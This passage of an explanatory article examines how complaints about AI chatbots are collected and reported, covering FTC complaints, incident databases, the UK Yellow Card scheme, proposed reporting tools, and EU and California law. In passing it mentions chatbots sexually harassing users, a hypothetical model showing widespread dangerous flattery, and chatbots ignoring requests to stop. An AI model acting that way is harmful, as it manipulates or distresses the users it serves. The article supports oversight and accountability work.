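The FTC told FedScoop that it uses complaints to decide where to direct its investigations, but did not say whether it was using any of these against an AI company. The 200 complaints can't be used as a count of chatbot misconduct, because many are about customer service. One person paying $100 a month for Claude complained about usage limits and said that Anthropic's support had not answered repeated messages.

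Anyone can submit a case to the AI Incident Database, which makes it useful for finding examples, but its entries can be far removed from the original conversations. In the entry on sexual harassment by Replika, for example, Futurism's *Those Horny Chatbots Are Apparently Now Sexually Harassing Users* (2023) retells Vice's account of what users had said. The entry also groups seven reports under a single incident, so a researcher who counted incidents would count all those users' experiences as one. Sidhu and colleagues list as an unsolved problem whether a failure that recurs across many people is one incident or many.

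The Yellow Card scheme has a different weakness, in that few people think of using it for an app. Humphreys, Gill and Ahmad (2025), in *Digital Mental Health Technology*, held focus groups and interviews with 200 people in the UK for the MHRA. Most of the adults had a mental-health condition. Most said that if an app harmed them, they would just stop using it and probably delete it. Nobody named the Yellow Card scheme without prompting. Some who saw its website weren't sure what happened to a report, and one called it "a black box".

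The MHRA has since made it clearer on the website that people can report digital mental-health products, according to its *Digital mental health technology*. However, the MHRA directs people to the scheme for regulated products, and some mental-health apps count only as wellbeing or lifestyle products. A general companion chatbot would probably fall outside the scheme unless its maker presented it as a medical device.

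FLARE-AI builds on a 2025 proposal by Longpre and others for standard reports of AI flaws. A user fills in one form and can send it to several developers, public databases and security organisations. The first questions establish whether harm has already occurred and whether someone could exploit the fault deliberately, and the answers determine the later questions. Security researchers tried early versions on flaws they had found. Nobody has yet measured whether FLARE-AI produces more reports or faster repairs, or whether it would suit someone in Brooks's position.

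Sending a report to more people still doesn't combine it with others. Flaw-reporting programmes usually handle each report separately, so 50 similar reports may get 50 replies without anyone noticing the pattern. Dai, Raji and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation*, propose a system that collects reports about one product, analyses them together over time and leads to action when a pattern appears. In their hypothetical ChatGPT example, users would submit transcripts with notes, and OpenAI would restore the previous model if the reports revealed widespread, dangerous flattery. They know of no such system in mainstream use for AI.

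### What the law requires

The main reporting rules in the European Union and California require companies to report to the authorities, but they don't create a public record of users' complaints.

Under Article 73 of the EU's AI Act, companies must report "serious incidents". Sidhu and colleagues quote the definition, which covers death, serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. It includes only harm that has happened, so companies don't have to report near misses under this article. They have two days to report disruption of critical infrastructure, ten days to report a death and 15 days to report any other serious incident.

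Article 73 covers high-risk systems, which include software for hiring and credit scoring but not companionship as such. An amending law in force since 27 July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), so Article 73 will presumably have little to apply to before then. Articles 55 and 85 are more relevant to a chatbot like ChatGPT. Since August 2025, Article 55 has required makers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. Article 85 lets anyone complain to a national authority about a suspected breach of the Act.

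Psychological harm like Brooks's might count as serious harm to health, while unwanted flirting alone probably would not. But a company can report only what it recognises, and the replies Brooks received suggest that a support team can miss a serious case even when the user describes it clearly. Automatic monitoring doesn't solve this problem. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative-AI cloud services in which people reported 38.3 percent of incidents. Those incidents were operational faults, so the share for harmful conversations could be quite different.

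California's companion-chatbot law, SB 243, took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert, but its reporting duty begins on 1 July 2027. From then on, companies must tell the state's Office of Suicide Prevention each year how many times they referred users to crisis services, and describe their procedures for handling suicidal thoughts, according to Skadden's *New California ‘Companion Chatbot’ Law Imposes Disclosure, Safety Protocol and Annual Reporting* (2025). The reports can't include users' personal information, and the office must publish data from them online, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 300 (Padilla)*.

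Referral counts don't measure complaints, and they are hard to interpret. A count could rise because more users are in distress, the app has more users, or the chatbot has become better at noticing distress, while a chatbot that missed every crisis would have a count of zero. The California Legislature's *CA SB243* also allows people to sue if they are injured because a company broke the law. A lawsuit may reveal conversations and internal records that the annual reports omit.

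Another California law, SB 53, requires developers of the most advanced models to report "critical safety incidents" within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The law defines these incidents as events such as catastrophic harm or loss of control over a model, so it is unlikely to cover a case like Brooks's.

### What better reporting would cost

Longer forms produce fewer reports, but the reports are more useful. Suppose 1,000 people encounter the same fault. With a short form, 100 might report it, 10 of them in enough detail to check. With a long form, only 30 might report it, but 21 of them in enough detail. In that case, the long form is better for confirming the fault, while the short one lets a wider range of people mention something the investigator hadn't thought of.

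The people who give up on a long form may be the ones in most trouble. Participants in Humphreys and colleagues' study thought that complaining would be hard for someone who was struggling, and that having to take screenshots could put people off. A sensible compromise is to require a few answers, fill in the technical details automatically and make the rest optional. Staff can then contact the people who sent the most serious reports, along with a random selection of the others. This requires paying trained people to read and reply.

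Transcripts create a privacy problem because they may reveal a user's sexual history or illness, or friends' secrets shared without their consent. Users can limit the risk by choosing an excerpt, but they may leave out something important. Removing names offers only limited protection, since Sidhu and colleagues cite research on identifying people in supposedly anonymous data. Separate permissions for the company, outside researchers and publication would give users more control but leave outsiders with fewer conversations to study.

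A complaint should not include sexual images of children, because possessing or submitting them can be illegal even when the purpose is to report them. FLARE-AI therefore blocks such reports and directs users to specialised authorities. A general complaint form should do the same.

Anonymous reporting protects people who fear embarrassment or retaliation, but it prevents follow-up questions and makes it hard to tell ten complainants from one person who complains ten times. FLARE-AI's design replaces the reporter's identity with a code that is hard to reverse. If the same person always gets the same code, analysts can count people without seeing their names.

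A regulator that publishes a table of the most complained-about chatbots gives activists and competitors a reason to file more complaints. Publishing the number of checked reports separately from the number received would weaken that incentive. Security researchers also warned Longpre and colleagues that slightly altered copies of a report could flood a reporting system, and suggested software that groups reports by meaning. The software should keep every report in a group, because genuine reports of the same fault can also look alike.

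Keeping reports inside the company avoids public campaigns, but outsiders then can't tell whether the company has ignored any. An independent auditor could read a random sample. If the company had wrongly dismissed 2 percent of its reports, a sample of 200 would have a 98 percent chance of including at least one of them. The auditor could also use receipt numbers collected from users to find reports missing from the company's records. Somebody has to pay for the audit, and users have to accept that another organisation may read their conversations.

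An outside organisation could collect the reports itself, as Dai and colleagues suggest for cases such as a charity investigating a bank's lending software. It would be more independent, but without the company's records it would have to rely on what users sent. It would also need some influence over the company, or its findings might change nothing.

Some participants in Humphreys and colleagues' study suggested that app stores should ask people who leave a one-star review for a mental-health app whether it harmed them, and direct them to the Yellow Card scheme. This would reach users while they are complaining and could turn a vague review into a detailed report. But Apple and Google would have to agree to do it, and the MHRA would have to sort through more reports about crashes or prices. The question would also miss everyone who deletes an app without reviewing it.

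Participants also proposed that apps regularly ask users how things are going and let them report both good and bad experiences. If an app asked a random sample of its users a specific question, such as whether the chatbot had ignored a request to stop in the past week, the company would learn roughly what share of those who answered had noticed the problem. Some people would ignore the question, others might find it intrusive, and users couldn't report harms they hadn't noticed.
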